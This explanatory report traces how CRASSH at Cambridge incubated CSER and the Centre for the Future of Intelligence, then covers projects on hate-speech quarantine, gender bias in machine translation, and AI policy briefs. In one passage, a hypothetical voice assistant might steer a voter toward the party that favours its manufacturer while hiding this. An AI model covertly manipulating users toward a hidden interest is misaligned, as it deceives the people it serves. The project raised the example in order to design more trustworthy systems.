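# CRASSH and Cambridge's other AI research bodies: the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Bennett Institute and Engineering

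## CRASSH and the founding of Cambridge's centres on existential risk and AI, 2001 to 2016

The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) brings together scholars from different departments at the University of Cambridge. Most of its projects are in the humanities, but it also helped start two Cambridge centres that study advanced technology and its dangers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Both now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023.

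Cambridge's Department of Engineering employs machine learning researchers, two of whom took senior roles in CFI. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy opened in 2018 and has been part of the Bennett School of Public Policy since 2025. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy studies the power of technology companies. It was CRASSH's main project on AI until July 2026, when it moved to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership. The university-wide initiative on AI is called ai@cam.

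CRASSH is older than the other bodies in this report except Engineering. The university launched it on 20 February 2001, with Ian Donaldson as its first director. Hugh Mellor, a philosopher and then a pro-vice-chancellor, chaired the two committees that oversaw it. Mellor thought Cambridge had done far better at raising outside money for the sciences than for other subjects, and he wanted "equivalents, in other subjects, of the laboratory", according to the University of Cambridge's *Launch of the new Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences*. The plan was for conferences, visiting fellowships and advice on grants, with some hope of drawing in scientists too. Twenty years later, CRASSH counted almost 30 research projects and more than 4,000 public events in its fundraising brochure *Expanding the Conversation* (2021). It is now based in the Alison Richard Building on the Sidgwick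 Site, the university's main humanities campus, and some of its projects have rooms nearby.

### What hosting involves

Hosting a project means giving it an address, staff support and a place in the university, but the host does not have to direct the research.

Research projects at CRASSH usually start with a grant application, which researchers make through the centre to an outside funder such as the Leverhulme Trust or the Wellcome Trust. According to CRASSH's guidance for applicants, its staff comment on early drafts and work out a detailed budget, and for some schemes the applicant doesn't need a Cambridge post. If the funder awards the grant, CRASSH hosts the project. This guidance is recent, so it is only a rough guide to what happened in the 2010s.

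The University of Cambridge seems to be the formal employer of CSER's staff. Its case study of CSER's work for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, lists the centre's researchers with the dates the university employed them. Cambridge submitted the case study, *Existential Risk*, under Philosophy, so a discipline, rather than CSER's host, CRASSH, got the credit for the research. The division was less clear in practice, since CRASSH's staff page *Haydn Belfield* lists CSER's administrator among CRASSH's own people from January 2017 to June 2018. It is harder to establish who managed whom day to day.

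CSER set its own research agenda, raised its own money and did its own recruiting. It had a management committee and an international advisory board. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* shows that in late 2018 CSER's staff reported to its management board on new hires, workshops and fundraising.

### The founding of CSER

CSER began with a conversation in a taxi. In the summer of 2011 Huw Price, an Australian philosopher who was about to take up Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professorship (a chair Mellor had once held), shared a cab in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn invested in start-ups, but spent much of the time trying to get people to think about "AI risk", the worry that machine intelligence might far exceed human intelligence, perhaps soon, and perhaps quickly once machines could improve themselves. Tallinn told Price that, in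 pessimistic moments, death in an AI accident seemed more likely than death from cancer or heart disease. Price told the story in *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2020), the Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter, and recalled having heard such ideas before, but never from someone so rooted in the computer industry who took them so seriously.

Price already knew Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist with related worries. Rees was then Master of Trinity College, where Price was about to become a fellow, and had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003. Price introduced the two men, and by the summer of 2012 the three were working to set up a centre. The university dates the centre's founding to November 2012.

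They chose to concentrate on new technologies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also wipe out humanity, but Price judged those risks to be low, constant and fairly well understood. Risks from technology might be higher and could change fast, and hardly anyone studied them. Price and Tallinn based the case for worrying about AI in particular on two simple arguments, which they gave to the University of Cambridge's news office in 2012. The first is that biology has already produced thinking matter in a space the size of a skull, so it would be irresponsible to assume that computers will never match it. The second is that a more capable species needn't be hostile to be dangerous. Gorillas are dying out because humans control their environment, and malice has little to do with it. Price and Tallinn admitted that neither argument gives a date or a probability, and took that uncertainty as a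 reason to do the research.

Price also argued that if serious academics avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction, they would add to the danger. Cambridge could lend it "academic respectability". When Price and colleagues first invited Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, the organisers of the series worried that the topic wasn't serious enough, and some thought it flaky.

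### CSER's years at CRASSH

The tie with CRASSH goes back at least to February 2014, when a recording called "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century" went onto the university's media site under CRASSH's name. A year later CRASSH opened a collection there for CSER's talks. Its description, CRASSH's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), places CSER within CRASSH under the management of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. (The university dates Ó hÉigeartaigh's employment from April 2015, two months after the collection opened, so either CRASSH updated the description later or the job began before the Cambridge contract did.)

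According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, nearly three years after the centre was founded. Until then, CSER consisted mostly of its founders, its advisers and a programme of talks.

Price doesn't mention CRASSH in his account of the founding, so any explanation of why CSER was housed there rather than in his own Faculty of Philosophy is partly guesswork. CRASSH was a clear fit, though, because CSER needed philosophers, biologists, lawyers and computer scientists, and CRASSH existed to house work that no single department would own. It could also offer practical help to a centre with almost no staff, including a working events programme. CSER started a monthly seminar series in January 2015 with a talk by Marc Lipsitch on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London spoke on AI risk in February,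 and Toby Ord of Oxford compared natural and human-made extinction risks in April. In June, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether human-level AI was looming or illusory. Shanahan and Boden also feature in the history of CFI.

The research staff grew after that. In 2018 CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and propagandists might exploit AI. Cambridge later credited the report with influencing OpenAI, which held back some of its results in early 2019. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a document written to demonstrate impact, although the university supported it with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition.

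CRASSH probably stopped hosting CSER between early 2019 and 2021, though the exact date is unclear. In a guide for an art exhibition in early 2019, CSER still described itself as a research centre within CRASSH. But in a report to its board a few months earlier, it had mentioned "in kind support from CRASSH" for the same exhibition, wording that could equally describe an outside sponsor. By 2021 CRASSH was citing CSER and CFI as proof that it could "ignite and incubate ideas" which then became independent centres. CRASSH also left CSER out of an undated list of projects that is recent enough to include the Minderoo Centre.

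Neither centre's account of itself gives a date or a reason for CSER's move out of CRASSH. CRASSH used the word "incubate" in a brochure aimed at donors, so the word is weak evidence that CSER simply outgrew its host. Some web summaries still place CSER at CRASSH, an understandable mistake because the university's media site still describes it as being there.

### The bid for a centre on AI

In January 2015 CSER helped the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, run a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. The following week the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, announced a competition for large new research centres and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". The call seemed perfect to Price for him and his colleagues.

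The bid succeeded. On 3 December 2015 Cambridge announced a grant of £10 million over ten years, one of four that the Trust made in the competition. Price was to direct the new centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani of the Department of Engineering as deputy. It would have its base in Cambridge and three "spokes", or partner groups, elsewhere: one at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, one at Imperial under Shanahan and one at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The partners expected to gain from it too. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, said the money would let the institute expand its own research, as the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) reported. (The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a current fundraising page, names only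 the spokes at Imperial and Berkeley.)

The announcements differ by audience in how much credit they give CRASSH for the bid. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credited the proposal to CSER and CRASSH together. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote for the Future of Life Institute's readers, described the proposal as developed at CSER. The university's press release described Ó hÉigeartaigh as helping to develop the proposal and CRASSH as supporting the centre. Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures* credited both centres with "pivotal roles". Price gave CRASSH the most credit, saying that so ambitious a proposal "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise".

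Press releases often thank people as a courtesy, and none of these accounts specifies what CRASSH did. The ideas and partners probably came mostly through CSER, while CRASSH provided the same help it gives other applicants: experience with funders, comments on drafts and a budget. That is a substantial contribution to a £10 million bid across four universities. CRASSH later made a slightly different claim, that it was home to the early research from which CFI grew.

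CFI was planned from the start as a "stand-alone centre" that would work closely with CSER. It opened in October 2016, with Stephen Cave as executive director, and Stephen Hawking and Boden spoke at the launch. Price remained academic director until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*. In May 2018 a joint CFI and CSER team led the track on trust in AI at the United Nations' AI for Good summit, and that September the two centres ran joint workshops with the government of Singapore.

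### What CFI was meant to add

CSER already worked on AI, but Price saw a distinct role for CFI. It was narrower than CSER because it dealt only with AI, and broader because it dealt with more than risks. Even if people managed the dangers safely, AI would still raise hard questions about how to live with it, and Price saw no reason to think that avoiding the worst outcomes would automatically deliver the best ones.

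Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the two centres in much the same way, but with a different emphasis. CSER's focus in this area was catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. CFI would keep the long-term safety of AI "at its core" and add nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, along with philosophical questions about different kinds of intelligence. *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, described CFI's remit as only "slightly broader". The Forum's readers included many of the people already funding or working on existential risk, and too much breadth might have sounded to them like a loss of focus.

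The centre's ten years of funding and about ten new postdoctoral posts were also meant to let researchers build careers in a field that had mostly depended on short grants and private donations. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this one of the most important things the centre would achieve.

The research reflected this breadth. *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an article Price wrote for philosophers of science after the launch, described ten projects. Some addressed technical questions, such as how to align AI reliably with human values or make machine learning systems fair and their decisions understandable. Others dealt with AI and democracy, or the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Most of the ten had members at more than one institution. Price also saw the projects as a recruiting network, the "root structure" through which CFI would reach researchers in other fields.

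### The engineers, and CRASSH's director

The classicist Simon Goldhill had directed CRASSH since October 2011, according to Academia Europaea's *Simon Goldhill*. The announcements of CFI do not list a post for him in the new centre, and Price thanked CRASSH as an institution.

Engineering had a more formal role. Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering and a machine learning researcher, was CFI's second in command from the beginning. In *The future of intelligence*, the Department of Engineering's copy of the announcement, he pointed to machines nearing human ability at tasks such as recognising images, translating and driving, and argued that people needed to understand where this was leading.

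Adrian Weller, a director of research in machine learning in the same department, led CFI's project on trust and transparency, according to a profile by CSaP, the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The project examines how AI systems reach their decisions, when people can rely on them and when they are likely to fail. Weller does not appear in the 2015 announcements and probably joined later. His profile on CFI's website gives his title as programme director for trust and society. It also lists a paper from February 2024. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" has 19 authors, including Weller, Belfield and Shahar Avin of CSER, and Diane Coyle, an economist at the Bennett Institute.

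## CRASSH's own technology projects and their ties to Politics and Engineering, 2013 to the early 2020s

While CSER and CFI were growing into separate centres, CRASSH also ran shorter projects on digital technology. The early ones linked it to the university's politics department, and in a later one linguists and engineers built and tested software together.

The first project, Conspiracy and Democracy, ran from 2013 to 2018 with money from the Leverhulme Trust, which also funded CFI. The historian Richard Evans directed it with David Runciman, a professor of politics, and John Naughton, who trained as a systems engineer and writes about technology for the *Observer*, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. It studied conspiracy theories, so it is relevant here mainly because of the people who ran it. Runciman and Naughton soon began a second project, which focused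 on technology.

### Technology and Democracy

Private donors funded the new project, Technology and Democracy, which had two research fellows, the historian Daniel Wilson and the lawyer Nóra Ní Loideain. Its premise was that nobody could yet know what the internet would do to society. CRASSH compared the public of the 2010s to the citizens of Mainz in 1477, who, two decades after Gutenberg's printing revolution began there, had no idea how print would shape the next 400 years.

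Runciman and Naughton wanted to know whether computers and robots would take middle-class jobs, and how democracies would cope if they did. They also asked whether privacy could survive constant surveillance by governments and companies, and whether lawmakers could keep up with the technology. Their Technology and Democracy project dealt mostly with systems already in use and the power they gave their owners, while CSER, also at CRASSH in those years, worried about future AI that might end civilisation.

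Work was a regular theme of its events. The earliest one CRASSH lists, in May 2015, was about innovation and employment, and another in January 2016 was about white-collar jobs. In May 2017 Frank Pasquale, an American law professor and visiting fellow on the project, gave a talk criticising the popular story that a machine will replace anyone whose work it can record and imitate. He thought this vision was too modest. People want to contribute something as well as be served, he argued, so societies should favour "humane automation", meaning technology that improves workers' skills and opportunities. According to the summary of the talk in Cambridge University's *Technology and Democracy*, a collection of recordings, consumers, professionals and policymakers can all promote this kind of automation.

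The project's work on surveillance included submissions to Parliament as well as talks. Parliament was then considering the Investigatory Powers Bill, which set out what the British state could intercept and collect. Ní Loideain sent written evidence to the joint committee on the draft bill, to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and to the committee that examined the revised version. The joint committee on the draft bill also published the findings of an ad hoc working group in its report of February 2016, the same month that CRASSH held a symposium called "Oversight or Theatre?". Naughton sent evidence to the House of Lords select committee on AI in September 2017. CRASSH lists the submissions but does not trace any effect on the law.

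The project's event on 24 November 2017 took its name and its questions from *Pax Technica*, a book by the Oxford internet scholar Philip Howard about the "internet of things", the growing network of everyday objects with sensors and internet connections. Howard thought this network might bring a kind of stability to world politics, rather like that of the Cold War stand-off but based on a pact between governments and big technology firms. Governments might lose much of their ability to control the network while companies and criminals gained power from it.

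Howard gave the keynote, and three panels followed. Runciman chaired the one on geopolitics, where Naughton spoke alongside Ross Anderson of the university's Computer Laboratory and the investor Bill Janeway. Naughton then chaired a panel on security with Jon Crowcroft, also of the Computer Laboratory, and Chris Doran of the chip designer ARM. Wilson chaired the last, on privacy, with Ní Loideain (by then at the University of London) and Anil Madhavapeddy of the Computer Laboratory. The technical speakers came from computer science and industry, and none came from the Department of Engineering, although one of its professors was already deputy head of CFI.

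The project's end date is unclear. The Minderoo Centre describes it as a two-year project, from 2014 to 2016, but CRASSH's list of events starts in May 2015 and runs to the *Pax Technica* day. Perhaps the first grant lasted two years and the work continued with other funding. The *Pax Technica* day is the safer end date for the project's activity.

The two leaders of Technology and Democracy went on to work on the subject in other Cambridge bodies. Runciman became the founding director of the Centre for the Future of Democracy, part of the Bennett Institute, and sat for a time on the advisory board of the Minderoo Centre, according to the latter. Naughton co-founded the Minderoo Centre and chaired that board. Technology and Democracy is the Minderoo Centre's closest predecessor, since the two share a host, a leader and much of their name. The project's link to the Bennett Institute is weaker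 because it depends on Runciman's career, and CRASSH did not run the project jointly with the institute.

### Giving Voice to Digital Democracies

In October 2018 CRASSH gained a project with much closer ties to Engineering, Giving Voice to Digital Democracies. It studied AI that communicates in language, such as virtual assistants, translation software and the systems that sort social media posts. The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded the project, which was part of Cambridge's Centre for the Humanities and Social Change.

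CRASSH's project *Giving Voice to Digital Democracies* introduced its subject with the example of a voter who asks Siri how to vote. Siri might compare the parties' promises with its information about the voter's values, or it might recommend whichever party offered its manufacturer the best tax breaks, and the voter couldn't tell which it had done. The project aimed to produce design objectives for more trustworthy systems. One of its main questions was how far social biases can be removed from such systems.

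Ian Roberts, a professor of linguistics, was principal investigator. The co-investigators were Bill Byrne, a professor of electrical engineering, and Ann Copestake, a professor of computational linguistics. Marcus Tomalin managed the project and was the main personal link between the two sides. According to CRASSH, he had worked on speech recognition and machine translation in Engineering's Machine Intelligence Laboratory since 1998 and had directed studies in philosophy since 2007. Stefanie Ullmann and Shauna Concannon were the postdoctoral researchers.

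CRASSH called the project "humanities-led", but its two best-documented results both depended on engineering.

### Quarantining hate speech

The first was a proposal by Ullmann and Tomalin (2019), in *Quarantining online hate speech*. Ullmann listed CRASSH as an address and Tomalin listed the Department of Engineering. At the time, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube mostly waited for users to complain about a post and then asked human moderators to judge it. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators. The target had usually read a post by the time a moderator removed it, and the moderators had to read it too.

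Ullmann and Tomalin borrowed their alternative from email security. A spam filter scores each message, and if the score is high enough, it puts the message in a holding area instead of the inbox. They proposed treating hate speech the same way:

1. Someone submits a post, and a classifier (a program trained on examples that people have labelled) scores it from 0 to 1.
2. A post with a low score appears as usual. The system holds back one with a high score.
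3. The person it targets gets a warning with the sender's name, the suspected type of hate speech and the score, shown on a dial called the "Hate O'Meter".
4. That person decides whether to read the post and, in the basic version, whether it may appear at all.

Suppose a stranger writes a homophobic insult under an athlete's video. The classifier scores it 0.86, and the athlete has set the system to hold any comment scoring above 0.7 (both numbers are invented). The athlete sees a warning about possible homophobic abuse and can delete the comment unread. Ullmann and Tomalin had in mind the American skier Gus Kenworthy, who received many such comments on YouTube after coming out as gay.

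The dial's reading is based on the classifier's confidence, but Ullmann and Tomalin treat the reading as a measure of how harmful the post is, and their proposal does not address the difference. The classifier might be almost certain about a crude insult and unsure about a veiled death threat, which would then get the lower reading.

The more obvious objection to quarantine was that classifiers make mistakes. Ullmann and Tomalin cited an earlier system that correctly identified 91% of offensive tweets but only 60% of those that counted as hate speech. They presented quarantine as a plan for when the technology had improved. The University of Cambridge's *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers* reported that Tomalin's laboratory had raised accuracy from 60% to 80% and hoped to have a prototype in early 2020. The university didn't say which test produced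 the 80% figure, so it may not be comparable with the 60%.

Even a decent classifier would hold back many harmless posts, because hate speech is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts were hateful, a classifier that caught 80% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would hold 80 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones. (These rates are also invented.) Such mistakes do less harm under quarantine than under automatic deletion, since the recipient can release the post. But someone who gets hundreds of false warnings might well stop reading them.

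The other main objection was about free speech. Ullmann and Tomalin replied that quarantine is a middle course between allowing everything and banning things outright, because senders can write what they like and recipients choose what to read. Tomalin told the university's news office that the system would give a warning but "it's always your call".

That reply works better for some versions of the scheme than for others. In the "bipartite" version, a held post becomes public only if both sender and recipient agree, so the recipient can veto what everyone else reads. A politician could use that veto to hide harsh criticism that the classifier had mistaken for hate. The bipartite version would also fail when both sides consent, as in Ullmann and Tomalin's example of one neo-Nazi writing on another's page. Their "multipartite" version addresses this second problem by warning every reader as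 well. In the "elective" version, users choose which kinds of hate speech they want warnings about. This version is the easiest to defend on free-speech grounds, because each person's choice affects only what that person sees.

The extra clicks were partly deliberate. Social media companies try to remove "friction", meaning anything that slows users down, but Ullmann and Tomalin thought some friction would be useful if it made posting abuse tiresome.

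They also admitted that the method worked only on text. A notorious 2013 Facebook meme paired harmless words with a picture that made them a joke about violence against women, and no text classifier of the time would have caught it.

### Gender bias in machine translation

The second result came from an experiment that challenged common advice about AI ethics. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission had recommended removing bias from data before training a system on it. Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021) tested that advice on English-to-German translation software in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*.

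The problem is easy to see in German because most words for occupations have a gender. A male doctor is an *Arzt* and a female doctor is an *Ärztin*. In a 5% sample of the training data, "doctor" matched the male word 853 times and the female word 35 times, although about 45% of Germany's doctors were women in 2014. A system that learns from such text tends to translate "doctor" as *Arzt* even when the doctor in the English sentence is a woman.

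Correcting the data by hand was out of the question. At five seconds a sentence, one person working without sleep would need five and a half years. Tomalin and colleagues therefore tried three automatic methods and trained a new system from scratch on each result:

- Downsampling removes data. They dropped any sentence that mentioned unequal numbers of men and women on the English side.
- Upsampling repeats data. They duplicated sentences until mentions of men and women balanced overall.
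- Counterfactual augmentation adds new data. They swapped the genders in English sentences, so that "he is a doctor" also produced "she is a doctor", and had an existing system translate the new sentences into German.

They also trained a system on all 17.2 million sentence pairs without changing the data to remove biases, then trained it for less than a minute on another 388 sentences. These all followed the pattern "The engineer finished her work", with a male and a female version for each of 194 occupations.

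The danger of training a finished system on something so small and repetitive is that it may forget much of what it knew. Tomalin and colleagues limited this with a technique called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parts of the system that matter most for its original task. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, an earlier technical paper from the Department of Engineering, give the formula:

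L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Training minimizes L′. L is the ordinary error on the new sentences, θⱼ is one of the system's adjustable numbers, and θⱼᴮ is the value it had before the extra training. Fⱼ estimates how much that number mattered to the original system, so changing an important number adds a larger penalty. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

To measure bias, the team used a public test of 3,888 sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". Here "her" refers to the doctor, so the correct German translation of "doctor" is *Ärztin*. Gender accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. The BLEU score measures general quality on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how closely a translation of ordinary news matches a human one.

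| System | BLEU | Gender accuracy | Male translations per female one | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Downsampled | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Counterfactual | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Extra training, no shared occupations | 40.6 | 71.2% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
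| Extra training | 40.8 | 78.3% | 1.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| Extra training with the penalty | 42.2 | 74.2% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The male–female gap measures how much better a system handles men than women. The stereotype gap measures how much better it handles male doctors and female nurses than female doctors and male nurses. Both gaps should be close to 0, and the ideal ratio of male to female translations is 1.

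All three attempts to balance the data made general translation worse, and only upsampling improved gender accuracy, by less than two points. Downsampling did very badly because it kept sentences that look neutral in English but become masculine in German ("engineers say" becomes *Ingenieure sagen*), while discarding some of the rare feminine forms. Its low stereotype gap is misleading, because the system translated nearly everybody as male. Upsampling probably helped so little because the repeated sentences also contained stereotypes. The counterfactual method relied on a biased system to translate the new sentences.

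The extra training did far better. With the penalty, gender accuracy rose by 14 points and BLEU fell by only half a point.

Some of that gain may come from practising words used in the test, which includes 86 of the 194 occupations. Tomalin and colleagues also tried a set that shared no occupations with the test, and accuracy still rose by 11 points. However, they did not combine that set with the penalty, so the best-balanced result in the table probably overstates the gain slightly. The test also covers only men and women, and only sentences where a pronoun shows the person's gender.

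Another objection was philosophical. If a society really does have more male than female engineers, data that reflects this is arguably accurate, and "correcting" it introduces a bias. Tomalin and colleagues accepted the point but argued that translation software influences how people write, so its designers may reasonably aim for something fairer than the data. They compared such software to a speed camera, which can't stop anyone speeding but still has an effect. They conceded they had no evidence that less sexist software makes people less sexist.

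In this collaboration, Danielle Saunders, an engineer, built the systems, Ullmann analysed the language in the data, and Tomalin wrote the first draft. Saunders and Byrne had already tested the method in Spanish and Hebrew as well as German. They had also found a way to apply it to commercial translation services without access to their software. They generated versions of the service's translation with different genders, then used their own corrected system to pick the best. So the technical idea came from Engineering, and the project at CRASSH used it to make an argument about policy.

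These systems are now outdated, and the one in the experiment had six layers, which is tiny by current standards. But developers of large language models follow the same order of work, training on vast amounts of raw text first and correcting the behaviour afterwards, although there is no reason to think they got the idea from Cambridge.

### From quarantine to counterspeech

The work on hate speech shifted from holding posts back to answering them. Counterspeech means replying to hateful or false posts, for instance by correcting a claim, making fun of it or warning of the consequences. The project was already looking at it in 2019 and held a workshop on it in September 2021. Ullmann and Tomalin then edited a book, *Counterspeech*, with chapters by linguists, lawyers, engineers and others. Ullmann explained in CRASSH's *Counterspeech* that the team had explored tools such as quarantine,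 but the most appealing strategies always turned out to be ones that users could easily apply themselves. None of the project's later accounts mentions a platform that adopted quarantine.

Writing counterspeech by hand takes time and can be upsetting, so automating it was the obvious next step. CSaP's page *Dr Stefanie Ullmann* lists a counterspeech generator among the tools Ullmann has helped develop, along with the quarantine tool and the translation work.

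Research elsewhere gives some reason for caution about such generators. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2025) found that people and simple classifiers could easily tell AI-written replies from human ones, which matters if readers discount replies they think are automatic. In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) favour having AI supply facts and support while people conduct the conversation. They also report that software still handles implicit hate and posts that combine words and images poorly, the weakness Ullmann and Tomalin had illustrated with the Facebook meme.

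Ullmann was affiliated with the Minderoo Centre by February 2024 and later worked there as a research associate on AI4Trust, a project funded by the European Union.

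## Joint policy work by the Minderoo Centre and the Bennett Institute, 2020 to 2025

The Minderoo Centre was already advising the British government when Ullmann joined. It wrote briefs on generative AI and the economy (2023) and on AI and copyright (2025) with the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and ai@cam.

### How the two bodies began

The Bennett Institute opened in 2018 in the Department of Politics and International Studies with money from the Peter Bennett Foundation, according to the institute's *About the Bennett Institute of Public Policy*. Michael Kenny, a professor of public policy, led it. Diane Coyle joined that spring as the first Bennett Professor of Public Policy and later became co-director.

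Kenny (2018), in *A New Public Policy Institute for the Age of Disruption*, traced much of the period's inequality and anger to the clash between new technologies and politics. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy was therefore interested in technology from the start, but mainly in its effects on governments and economies. The first research programmes covered place, progress, productivity and decision-making in government. In the institute's *Research and Vision 2019* (2019), Coyle described the effects of new technology as one of two themes underlying all this work, and announced the programme on the future of democracy that Runciman would lead.

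Naughton and Steven Connor, CRASSH's director, founded the Minderoo Centre in 2020 with five years of funding from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. An early aim was to work with newspapers such as the *Financial Times* to improve reporting on technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*. The centre formally launched in September 2021 with Gina Neff as executive director. By March 2022 it had eight researchers and professional staff.

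The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* gives four founding themes:

- public understanding of digital technologies
- work and its future in a digitised world
- the environmental impact of digital technologies
- the relationship between digital technologies and trust within society

In the first year Naughton led a team that made a short film about the emissions from manufacturing smartphones, and Neff co-wrote a report on how AI affects women's working lives. The centre also ran a workshop with the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The centre said that many of its recommendations, including clearer definitions of harm, appeared in the committee's report, though other witnesses may well have asked for the same things.

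Both bodies studied work. Coyle, at the Bennett Institute, specialised in productivity, or how much an economy produces with its workers and capital. The Minderoo Centre was more concerned with who controlled the technology and who paid for it.

People at the Minderoo Centre and the Bennett Institute already knew each other. Coyle sat on the Minderoo Centre's advisory board with Naughton, Runciman and Connor. Outside members included Emily Bell, who ran a centre for digital journalism at Columbia University. Advisory board members have little formal power, but the seat let Coyle see the centre's plans well before the first joint brief. It probably also helped that the politics department and CRASSH share the Alison Richard Building.

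### Evidence for the United Nations

In early 2023 the United Nations was collecting ideas for a Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement on principles for digital technology. The Minderoo Centre held group sessions and interviews that April and submitted the results. This was the centre's first big attempt to speak for researchers across Cambridge, and the Bennett Institute does not appear to have been involved.

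The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Evidence submitted to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) names 17 participants. Ten were the centre's own staff or affiliates, and the rest included a lawyer, two people from a human rights centre and the university's director of library services. None was listed under the Bennett Institute, CFI or CSER, so the centre slightly overstated the range of participants when it called the evidence "cross-Cambridge".

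The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Global Digital Compact Evidence* (2023) called for binding laws on AI based on the precautionary principle, which roughly means acting against a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. It also called for an international arrangement with the authority to ban technologies that posed too great a risk to the public, human rights or the environment. A follow-up workshop with Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law covered the legal side. The compact that UN members adopted in September 2024 is not legally binding and gives no one the power to ban AI systems.

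### Applying AI instead of building it

Ann Kristin Glenster, a lawyer at the Minderoo Centre, took part in that exercise. Six months later, Glenster and Sam Gilbert wrote a brief with a much more commercial aim. Gilbert, an affiliated researcher at the Bennett Institute, had been the first employee of a large insurance start-up. Coyle, Neff and Neil Lawrence, Cambridge's DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, signed the foreword.

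In *Generative AI* (2023), Glenster and Gilbert asked how Britain could use systems like ChatGPT to become more productive. They set aside the debate about superintelligence, CSER's main concern about AI, partly because the government's Frontier AI Taskforce was already dealing with it.

They mainly argued that Britain should not try to lead the world in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Training one took thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, at about $10,000 each. A £900 million British supercomputer would not be ready until 2026, and none of the three big American cloud companies had a GPU cluster in the country. Britain also had less venture capital, at $31 billion in 2022 against $235 billion in the United States. A typical British start-up, which raises about £1 million and looks for customers before seeking more, could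 not afford to train a foundation model.

Glenster and Gilbert were also unsure whether success would be worthwhile. Most developers had trained their models on much the same public data, so the models might become interchangeable commodities. Meta had just released a powerful model, Llama 2, that other businesses could use without paying to develop their own.

They saw more promise in products that adapt existing models to particular jobs. These cost less to develop, and Britain was already strong in financial technology, health technology and cybersecurity. They expected the largest gains to come when ordinary firms changed how they worked, as factories had when they adopted the assembly line.

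Software was their best example. Programmers with AI tools could write code up to 55% faster, and people who had never learned to program could now build software too. A London entrepreneur told them about a designer with no training in software development who had spent $140 making a travel site, ostensibly for cats, that covered thousands of cities. Gilbert disclosed involvement in one of the entrepreneur's projects. The same entrepreneur looked forward to teams of AI agents that could find suppliers and collect quotes for a heat pump. That was speculative in 2023, but agents now do far harder work.

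### Why they wanted an AI Bill

In 2023 the government planned for existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, in their own sectors. Glenster and Gilbert thought this more practical in some ways than a single law like the European Union's. But the principles were voluntary and, they wrote, "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". A business had little reason to follow them unless doing so gave it an advantage, and regulators might lack the money or legal powers to make it comply. More than ten bodies regulated digital technology, and they could easily produce conflicting rules.

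The economic case for a law was that people might refuse to use AI if they couldn't rely on companies to use it responsibly, and the gains in productivity would then be lost. Many employers had already banned ChatGPT for fear of leaking data. A law could also settle who is liable when a British firm builds a product on someone else's model and the product does harm.

Glenster and Gilbert wanted the AI Bill to put an ethical framework into law across several sectors and to forbid high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure where people could get hurt. A central AI office would coordinate the regulators and make sure they enforced the rules. Until Parliament acted, technical standards on transparency could fill some of the gap.

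They did not draft the Bill, and they admitted that drafting was the hard part, because very specific rules soon go out of date and very broad ones mean little. In an interview for ai@cam's *How do we regulate to ensure the development of AI* (2023), Glenster called the government's principles "little more than slogans" but thought it sensible to start with existing regulators, because legislation is slow.

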